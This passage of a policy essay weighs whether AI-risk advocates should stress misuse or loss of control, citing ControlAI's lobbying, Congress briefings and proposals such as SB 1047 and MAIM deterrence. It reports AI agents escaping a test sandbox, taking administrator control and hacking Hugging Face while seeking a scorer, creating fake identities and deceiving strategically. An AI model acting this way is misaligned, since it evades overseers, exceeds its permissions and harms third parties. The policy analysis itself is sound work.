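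The evidence also comes from the campaign itself, though García Martínez is careful about some of the problems this causes. She warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she counts what they do afterwards. But the people who accept a 45-minute briefing about AI are not typical of Parliament, and she initially looked for those already interested in the subject. ControlAI did not brief a similar group on misuse alone. Since most of her listeners knew little about AI, a clear first briefing on engineered viruses might have won just as many signatures.

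In 2026, lgonza and a co-author published the most detailed outside assessment of ControlAI's campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is not fully independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They declare this conflict of interest, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months of outreach by about three full-time staff. About 48.5 percent of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting.

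They conclude that the campaign was among the fastest they found in recent British politics, though that depends on which politicians one counts. The table divides their totals by the length of each campaign.

| Campaign | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | about 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | about 45 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 87 |

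ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, and the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as either campaign. ControlAI's result is still impressive for such an unfamiliar subject. By contrast, Parliament had adopted a net zero target before Zero Hour began, and Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. But none of the eight campaigns in the assessment was about AI misuse, so the assessment is better evidence of how well ControlAI works than of the effect of its framing.

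Signing is also much easier for a politician than passing a law. By May 2026 the campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which the Commons had not yet considered.

### Meetings with Congress

An early American campaigner put much less emphasis on loss of control. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. He spoke mostly to junior and mid-level staff. He had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but many found the danger plausible, and some said they were worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the computer system in the *Terminator* films.

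Few of the staffers planned to do anything about the problem. They often said they were glad someone else was thinking about it. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing a bill or taking a central part in another office's bill. Akash thought that about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill along. Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some.

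Akash had included loss of control in a longer list of dangers, but it was "rarely the main thing" he wanted to convey. Looking back, he would probably emphasise it more. His experience is slight evidence against leading with other dangers, but he had not tried leading with loss of control, which might have gone worse.

Comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* give two more reasons for caution. One commenter, who had also worked on AI policy in Washington, warned that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Akash later wrote that people had become more interested in sudden jumps in AI ability and in AI that automates AI research, so his 2023 meetings may be a poor guide to how the same offices would react now.

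ControlAI has since taken its blunter message to Washington and reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. According to lgonza, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members, and staff in more than 90 offices, in roughly nine months. These figures show that Congress will hear the message, but they don't measure what members did afterwards.

Members' public statements are a better sign of their views. By mid-2026, 40 current members of Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. An estimate published with the count has the number doubling every five and a half months, but that rate cannot have held for the whole period, because five members in early 2023 would have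 become more than the whole of Congress by mid-2026.

The figure of 40 also combines people with very different concerns. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an earlier and smaller count, shows why that matters. It used one AI model to search for every member's statements and another to score them, and some of the results were checked by hand. The method is rough, and it found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Of the 21 members the paper lists as taking AGI seriously, it describes seven as mainly or only concerned about losing a race to China. Another, Senator Mike Rounds, talked about "bad guys" using AI to create pandemics. A member can therefore talk about AGI without fearing that people will lose control of it.

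Members of Congress sometimes move from one danger to another in the same speech. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing on China at which Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems. She then asked whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

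*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026. It recounts worries about chatbots handling government data, AI-made pornographic images and AI's energy use. Many members were also alarmed by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The head of one think tank replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

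### Demonstrations of misuse

Advocates who lead with misuse can often demonstrate the danger with a laptop or a few physical objects. Rocco Casagrande, the biochemist who had tested Anthropic's chatbot, brought a small box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

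Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI dangers, built an app that made popular models produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for poliovirus and anthrax. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reports that officials saw it privately. The instructions may have looked more useful than they were, since the 2025 laboratory trial found that novices often could not make a model's answers work in the lab. CivAI also makes deepfakes. In Pluribus News's *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, an Arizona official who used its tool to train election staff said that more people now say, "Oh wow, I really get it now."

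The best-documented meetings of this kind took place in the House of Representatives in 2026. On 22 April, researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) let members question AI models whose safeguards had been removed. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member said the models had explained how to make a nuclear bomb. These details come from a Politico report that the committee reprinted in *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

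The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September. NCITE (2026) describes a staffer who asked a model to plan a terrorist attack, then asked whether to go through with it and got the answer "Yes, you should." The staffer called it "a real wake-up call". Representative Don Bacon had not known that such models existed. Crane, who had asked in April about humanity's destruction, also attended, so the same legislator can evidently be interested in both dangers.

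These reactions sound stronger than anything in ControlAI's accounts, but they are harder to interpret. NCITE and the committee were describing their own event, and being surprised by answers on a laptop doesn't commit anyone to act. Some of the answers may also have been less dangerous than they seemed. For instance, a search engine could probably suggest where to find a member of Congress.

The format may matter as much as the framing. Pedro Allende, a homeland security official at the September event, said that "seeing is believing" and that typing a question oneself was "irreplaceable" compared with reading a briefing paper. Advocates can demonstrate autonomous AI too. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* describes an exhibition on Capitol Hill where MIT AI Alignment showed both a voice-cloning tool and an AI system engaging in strategic deception.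 Organisers of such an event could compare the two dangers in the same format by asking visitors which exhibit worried them more.

### What have members said since the summer of 2026?

By September 2026, members of Congress were describing loss of control as something that had already begun. A letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings on the AI incidents and suggested that they might be "the canary in the coal mine". In a statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed a pause in AI development and a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

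Warnings from insiders mattered too. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes alarm in Congress after people at Anthropic, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, said that AI could end humanity. People familiar with negotiations over a bipartisan AI safety bill said that Coxon's resignation had largely prompted the talks, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The negotiators included Ted Cruz, who had asked rather dismissively about "killer robots" in January 2025. This is some evidence that a warning about extinction can move legislators who had not been receptive, although Coxon's came only weeks after news of real attacks by AI agents.

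A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September with "Rogue AI" in its title. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chair, argued that AI developers should be liable for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes his summary: "if you break it, you pay for it." Hawley was treating an agent that breaks into a company as a faulty product, a problem courts and legislators already understand. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu similarly compares an emergency shutdown power for AI to the switches on subways and jet skis, and to government recalls of contaminated food.

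Advocates can therefore also point to familiar remedies when they warn about autonomous AI, and neither Hawley nor Lieu had to begin with superintelligence. Their comparisons are incomplete because, unlike contaminated lettuce, an autonomous AI might resist a recall, but they give legislators something to propose.

Legislators who agree about the problem still disagree about what to do. At the September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the companies' "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party and the White House. eNCA's *Alarm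 over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found little agreement on whether the government should intervene at all. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* predicts that Democrats will try to intervene when they take control of Congress in 2027, against resistance from President Trump.

### Separating the framing from everything else

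Advances in AI, alarming incidents and more meetings could all have made legislators more receptive, whichever danger advocates put first. By ControlAI's own figures, one in three politicians had signed its statement by May 2025, but the rate for the whole campaign to May 2026 was 48.5 percent. If both figures count the same thing, roughly 60 percent of those briefed in the second year must have signed. The statement was the same throughout, so something else, such as these influences, probably caused most of the rise.

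García Martínez suggests several causes. After the first 40 to 50 supporters, politicians began introducing her to colleagues, and members found it easier to sign once people they trusted had signed. More constituents wrote to their MPs. Fake sexual images made AI harms harder to ignore, and AI was visibly improving. She also had more practice giving the briefing.

Advocates could measure the effect of the briefings by inviting legislators in random order. Legislators still waiting would have seen the same new models and the same news as those already briefed, so a difference in what the two groups said in public would probably come from the briefings. To estimate the effect of a major incident, advocates could compare signing rates in the weeks just before and after it, when the briefing and the available AI had hardly changed.

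Advocates could test the framing itself by randomly assigning legislators to a briefing on one danger or the other, keeping the demonstration format and the final request the same. If 35 percent signed after one briefing and 50 percent after the other, advocates would need about 170 briefings of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. ControlAI took almost a year and a half to give 140 in total. If the rates were 35 and 60 percent, about 60 of each would be enough.

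Legislators also talk to one another, so one who was briefed on misuse might sign because a friend was briefed on loss of control. Briefers would need to ask about such conversations and record the answers. ControlAI could learn something sooner, without an experiment, by asking each new supporter to say in a sentence how they think AI could cause extinction.

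## Which policies does each framing support, and which does it leave out?

A politician who accepts a warning about AI will want to know what to do next, as the parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez did. The framing affects the answer because many safeguards are designed for cases where somebody is trying to do harm. Checking customers' identities, for instance, does not stop an agent that attacks another company while its own developer is testing it.

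The table shows how ten common measures would work in that situation and in the opposite one, where a model does exactly what a criminal user wants.

| Measure | An agent does harm in its developer's own test | A well-aligned model serves a criminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks on users | No help, because the developer is the user | Helps, unless the criminal has a convincing false identity |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Little help, because nobody asked for the harm | Helps, unless the criminal can trick the model |
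| Limits on open model weights | No help, because the model is still inside the company | Helps, because the company can still block the criminal |
| Protection of weights from theft | Little help, because the agent can attack without leaving | Helps against a criminal who would steal the model |
| Chip export controls | No help if the developer can buy chips legally | Little help, because the criminal only needs access to a model |
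| Outside testing | Helps if it happens early enough | Helps to find weak safeguards before release |
| Incident reporting | Helps to prevent a repeat | Helps if the company notices the crime |
| Alignment research | Addresses a likely cause | May make the model more useful to the criminal |
| Safety conditions on training and internal use | Helps most directly | Little help, because the crime happens after release |
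| Limits or pauses on development | Helps if the limit comes before the dangerous model | Keeps stronger models from the criminal, but not existing ones |

The first five measures suit the misuse framing because they keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, but they do little when there is no malicious user. Alignment research and rules on internal use fit the autonomous-AI framing better, but they offer little protection against criminals. Outside testing, incident reporting and limits on development can help in both cases, depending on the details.

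Some of the first five also help indirectly against autonomous AI. Agents in AISI's test created fake online identities, and a cloud company that checks its customers carefully might stop an agent from using one to rent servers. Export controls could reduce the number of developers capable of building a system they can't control. But an advocate who wants a measure for these reasons has to explain them, or officials will design it only to catch people.

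### An agent does harm before release

Suppose a developer tests how well its new agent can hack. It turns off the agent's refusals, because they would hide what the agent can do, and uses machines it believes are cut off from the internet. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's systems, much as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Filters and customer checks are irrelevant here. The agent could still have learned to leave outsiders alone whatever its task, and one of Anthropic's research models stopped after working out that its target was real. Such restraint is closer to alignment than to refusing a customer's request. Protecting the weights wouldn't have prevented the break-in either, because an agent can attack over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer needs security against its own agents as well as against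 outside attackers.

Rules that begin at release also come too late. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would never have faced a pre-release test, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. A useful rule would cover training and internal use. It might require the developer to prove that a test environment is isolated, watch the agents as they work, and stop the test if they get out. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, and the company restarted the tests two days later. A rule requiring an outside review before restarting would have applied six days before the attack began.

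Incident reporting could have helped even earlier, since staff had noticed suspicious activity in June. But if developers had to report only malicious use, they could leave out everything that happened in this case. A duty to report unauthorised access, including failed attempts and access to the developer's own systems, would apply whether or not anybody meant harm.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, look for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. These include mandatory risk assessments by outsiders, clear liability for harm, know-your-customer rules, less competition between developers, and a requirement that developers submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The list is promising, but it places the outside assessments before deployment. To cover a developer's own experiments,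 a legislator would have to count them as deployment or write a separate rule for them.

### A well-aligned model serves a criminal

Suppose a criminal subscribes to an AI agent and asks it to break into a hospital's payment system. The agent interprets the request correctly, works competently and reports its progress honestly. If alignment means doing what the user wants, this is not an alignment failure.

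AI companies usually aim more broadly, training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness is supposed to make a model refuse to help criminals. But the three aims can conflict, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often exploit this. The operators of the 2025 spying campaign did so by claiming to be a security firm, and a model that was more honest about its own failures would have been more useful to them.

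Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that techniques that make AI more controllable also make it more useful to a tyrant or a terrorist, because someone who cannot make a system follow instructions reliably will struggle to carry out a long plan with it. Their argument is about future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. They think the same trade-off might exist for current systems, though with less severe risks from both misuse and loss of control.

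In principle, a system could be aligned with the interests of everyone its actions affect, and it would then not help one group dominate the rest. The trade-off arises in practice because whoever controls a model can often change its aims. Any user can try a deceptive prompt. Someone who can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, can cheaply remove its safeguards. Someone who has the weights can also alter the model's internal workings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider open weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse.

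Making an AI system easy to correct creates a similar problem. People who fear loss of control want operators to be able to change the system's goals or switch it off. But a criminal who gains the operators' access can change its goals too. A system that resisted every attempt to misuse it would be safer from criminals, but its rightful owners might struggle to correct it if its judgement turned out to be bad.

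Alignment research remains useful because it is one of the few measures that address why the agent in the first case attacked anyone. But a government can't assume that funding it will take care of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour combining alignment research with good governance and work on robustness, which makes a model behave consistently even when someone tries to trick it.

Some technical work helps with both dangers. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo points out that monitoring an AI's behaviour requires much of the same equipment as monitoring its users. He also compares an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to misbehave with one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. In both cases, researchers must find the unusual input that makes the model behave very differently. And if one AI can send another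 a message that makes it do something harmful, the problem is similar to a person tricking a chatbot. Developers could therefore justify this work to a legislator who accepted only one framing.

### When the misuser is already powerful

The criminal in the example has little power, since the company can close the account and the police can make an arrest. Buck Shlegeris argues that people use "misuse" for two very different dangers. AI might let weak groups do enormous harm, especially where attack is easier than defence. It might also make powerful people much more powerful, such as a president planning a coup or the head of an AI company.

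Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may stop a terrorist, and so may removing dangerous knowledge from its training data. These measures are much weaker against a chief executive who can order a version without safeguards, or a government that takes over the company. Better security against theft has the same limitation, because these people don't need to steal the model. Shlegeris suggests security against a company's own insiders, and transparency so that a small group cannot act in secret. He worries that developers will present their work against terrorists as a solution to misuse in general and neglect misuse by powerful people, which concerns him more.

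In reply to Shlegeris, one person suggested that refusals could still hinder a chief executive, because the ordinary model would decline to help with a coup and the company could restrict access to any version that would agree. This is a fair point about a company where others can block the chief executive's request, but these safeguards offer less protection against a government with legal authority to use the model.

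Policy conclusions can also reverse depending on who the misuser is. People usually discuss AI and bioweapons as a terrorist threat, which is a reason not to publish model weights. Ngo observes in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A hostile state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so open models might add little to its attack while helping everyone else prepare a defence. Someone who worries mainly about hostile states could therefore want more open models.

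Ngo's argument depends on how much defenders would gain. An open model might help a small country design a vaccine, but the country would still have to make and distribute the vaccine during an outbreak, and terrorists would get the model too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that open weights let independent researchers study safety and make it harder for a few people to monopolise AI, but also make it harder to ensure that those who run the model keep it aligned. A legislator deciding whether to allow open weights has to judge whose misuse is most threatening, as well as whether misuse is the main danger.

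Ngo goes further and proposes that, instead of separating misuse from misalignment, we think about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. It often wouldn't matter whether the humans or the AIs were in charge. This is a sensible way to think about an attack in progress, since Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders before it knew whose they were. But OpenAI's agents seem to have been seeking information about a scorer, not power. The distinction also matters once an attack is over, because someone has to decide whether to prosecute a person or retrain a model.

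### If the danger is the wrong hands, why not get there first?

Some advocates worry that the misuse framing encourages a race. If AI is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands, a government that trusts itself has reason to build the most powerful systems first and keep them from everyone else. Slowing down would then help its enemies. The autonomous-AI framing weakens this argument because a system that nobody can control also threatens the country that built it.

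It can be hard to discuss a pause in AI development without returning to the race with China. In the May 2025 interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vice President J.D. Vance was unsure whether the government could pause, because if China carried on, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI run by the People's Republic of China.

When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked about AI that people could not control, Vance worried about who would control it. Vance said he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, who predicted imminent disaster from AI, so a politician can evidently hear about autonomous AI and still be thinking about China.

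Advocates disagreed about what Vance's reply meant. Some thought it showed that the warning had failed, because politicians who must choose between a pause and beating China will always reject the pause. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president had not dismissed the idea, given Washington's long competition with China over technology. Both readings are possible, but Vance's stated doubt was about whether China would stop too. An advocate would probably answer that doubt better with a way to inspect Chinese data centres than with another argument about AI's dangers.

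People can also use the autonomous-AI framing to justify a race. Someone who expects careless developers to lose control of their AI may conclude that the most careful developer should build advanced AI first, or that a government should put all advanced development into a single project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, mentions but rejects an extreme version called a "pivotal act". One group, which might not be a government, would use advanced AI to do something like "melting all GPUs", the chips that run AI, so that nobody could lose control of a superintelligence. Any group able to do this would have the sort of power that worries Shlegeris, and everyone else would have to trust it.

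*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the best outcomes involve an American government that is very alert to advanced AI, but that the worst involve one that is almost as alert. If this is right, alerting officials is risky under either framing unless advocates also propose something for them to do besides speeding up AI development.

### A nuclear-style programme for both dangers

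*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, an AI executive, offers such a proposal. It borrows from nuclear policy and combines deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness (not falling behind other countries in AI).

Non-proliferation deals mainly with misuse. It would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, check customers, have models refuse dangerous requests and involve the government in testing. The paper treats loss of control as a separate threat, for which it proposes containing and monitoring AI systems.

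*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence as a response to both dangers. It predicts that each great power will feel threatened by a rival that is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may use it to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, other states have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to discourage states from trying to build superintelligence.

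"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's AI projects if it tries to gain dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Officials can support it whether they worry only about Chinese domination or only about loss of control. It also answers part of the race argument, because a country that rushed ahead would invite an attack.

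MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM involves striking first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute that Soares leads, tests the plan against seven conditions for deterrence and finds the red lines especially weak. Hendrycks had suggested drawing one at a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. But AI takes over research gradually, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act, or may see it too late. Sabotage might also cause only a delay, because a developer can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy equipment,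 probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also question the incentive, because a country that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway and may prefer to risk the sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to see each other's progress than the plan assumes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He fears that the two would watch each other with near-paranoia and start a war over ambiguous evidence.

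Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. They write that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure, and that no rival seems eager to test the limit. They add that, in most projections, the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to act. Even if the threat fails to stop a rival, it could still slow the project and push it away from the riskiest methods.

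They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is partly convincing, since governments already have reasons to spy on and disrupt their rivals. But a declared policy of striking first could still add to the danger by making leaders quicker to act on poor intelligence.

The two halves of the programme also conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that making projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage could leave states with only the threat of missiles, making the stand-off dangerously unstable. Better protection against thieves could therefore weaken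 the deterrent meant to prevent reckless development.

MAIM would also have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI itself noticed it. A foreign intelligence agency would have had to notice it sooner, then decide that a cyber test justified sabotage. The programme's proposals for containment and monitoring are more relevant to such accidents than its threats are.

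Mazarr proposes instead that America and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each prepares for attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps and to bring a series of emergencies, some caused by hostile people and others by AI systems acting unprompted. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected from both. This is an advantage over measures that depend on finding a culprit, but it relies heavily on his forecast. If a superintelligence appeared suddenly, a well-prepared hospital would offer little protection. Mazarr would also hide and disperse AI infrastructure to protect it, which is nearly the opposite of the visibility that MAIM requires.

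MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which inspectors could see more easily than they could judge what a model can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI. They argue for it on three grounds: misaligned superintelligence, instability between countries and misuse by malicious people. An advocate can therefore argue for a halt to someone who fears only one of these. But the treaty would leave today's models available, so governments would still need model refusals and customer checks to keep criminals from using them.

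## Has loss of control dropped out of policy where misuse came first?

Critics of leading with misuse fear it will produce a law that stops chatbots from helping terrorists but does nothing about systems that act on their own. Most of the declarations, bills and laws on advanced AI that governments and legislators have produced since 2023 begin with weapons or cyberattacks, but most also cover systems acting on their own. The clearest exceptions come from Washington.

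| Text | Danger it lists first | Does it cover a system acting on its own? | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK summit, November 2023 | Misuse | Yes, as a separate topic | None |
| Four senators' framework, April 2024 | Weapons and cyberattacks | No | Proposal only |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Weapons | Yes | Vetoed |
| UK institute's new name, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Not in the examples ministers gave, though the work continued | None |
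| US centre's new remit, June 2025 | Cyberattacks and weapons | Not by name | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Weapons | Yes | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Weapons | Yes | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Weapons | Yes | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Yes | Bill |
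| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyberattacks and weapons | Yes, if it hacks | Voluntary |

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the four risks that delegates discussed: misuse, mainly by people outside governments; unexpected capabilities; "rogue AI"; and the effects on society as AI spreads. Misuse looked like the easiest to agree on. CSIS expected little trouble agreeing on safeguards against biological weapons, because every country present had joined the treaty banning them.

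Delegates were less worried about rogue AI. They thought current systems were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk. But they resolved to draw up a list of decisions that nobody should hand to an AI system.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned in a single sentence of both "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration was not binding, but the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses nearly the same two phrases where it explains what risks the largest models might pose. A summit that began with misuse therefore helped put loss of control into a binding law.

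The loudest complaint at the time was that delegates had neglected everyday harms. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of AI-formulated bioweapons, but in the same speech she described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Most of the civil society groups in London for the summit had no invitation to Bletchley Park, so they met at the British Library.

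President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, listed dangers in a similar order. It was most specific about biology, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences at a lower level of computing power than other models. But its definition of a dangerous general-purpose model also included "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, listed third after helping people make weapons and powerful cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

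### Four senators and four risks

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent colleagues their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. It is closer than any other real text to the law that critics fear, because it covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks but has no heading for a system that acts on its own.

Its strict remedies would have required companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power to vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers of the largest models would have had to notify a federal overseer before training, build in safeguards against the four risks, and obtain a licence before release. But a developer could have met every condition with a model that had learned to deceive the developer's staff, as long as the model did not help with any of the four kinds of attack.

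Checks for cyber risk might have caught some autonomous behaviour by accident. An official who tested how well a model could hack would have been testing the skill that OpenAI's agents later used on Hugging Face. But the usual safeguard, refusing hackers' requests, would not have stopped those agents.

The omission was probably deliberate, because the idea of loss of control was already circulating in the Senate. In December 2023 Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a forum on "doomsday scenarios". In her written statement, Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, listed three ways extremely advanced AI might threaten humanity: accidents, misuse and structural disruption. She put accidents first, giving the example of a misaligned system that launches military weapons or refuses to launch them.

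Omaar compared talk of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She still proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, to watch for signs of artificial general intelligence and prepare a response. None of the four senators behind the framework had organised the forum, and they may not have read her statement. But Biden's order had named the evasion of human control less than six months before they published the framework, so the idea was not obscure.

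After Romney retired, other senators brought loss of control back to the Senate. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for compulsory testing of advanced AI at the Department of Energy, including tests for loss-of-control scenarios.

### What was in SB 1047?

Advocates argue most about California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Its opening findings fit the misuse framing. They warn that AI could help create weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as tools for cyberattacks.

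The bill's definitions go further than its findings. Its term for the danger was "critical harm", which included mass deaths from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Even without a malicious user, harm on the same scale counted if it came from a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

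The duties were also relevant to both dangers. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if that behaviour raised the risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face two years later fits this description fairly well.

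In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which leaves out the shutdown provision and the duty of care. He is right that the legislature softened the bill, for example by dropping a proposed new agency and limiting when the attorney general could sue. He is also right that someone could read the whole bill without learning that some of its supporters feared human extinction.

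Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024.

### Did mild wording sink the bill?

Soares had advised people drafting the bill to be much more explicit. He wanted it to state that it addressed "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders", and to contain rules strong enough to deal with that danger. He has since stressed that he meant a different bill, and that adding the word "extinction" and a few restrictions to the existing one would not have been enough.

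He thinks the mild wording misled politicians about the bill's purpose, and cites Ted Cruz's and J.D. Vance's attacks on AI regulation as evidence. He also suspects that SB 1047 did harm just by being proposed, because it implied that serious people could not mention extinction and that annual reports would do much to solve the problem.

A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson from the same veto. The friend thought SB 1047 had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. This is Soares's account, and the friend has not published their own. When endorsements for Soares's book came in later, the friend told him that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept. The friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, since boldness working in 2025 doesn't mean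 it would have worked in 2023.

Buck Shlegeris also thought a stronger bill would have had less chance of becoming law, because opponents would have had more to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked Soares who would have changed sides to support a stronger bill. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill surely would not have, and Shlegeris thought they had probably persuaded Newsom. He considered the actual bill worth having as protection against an AI takeover, though it fell far short of everything he would want.

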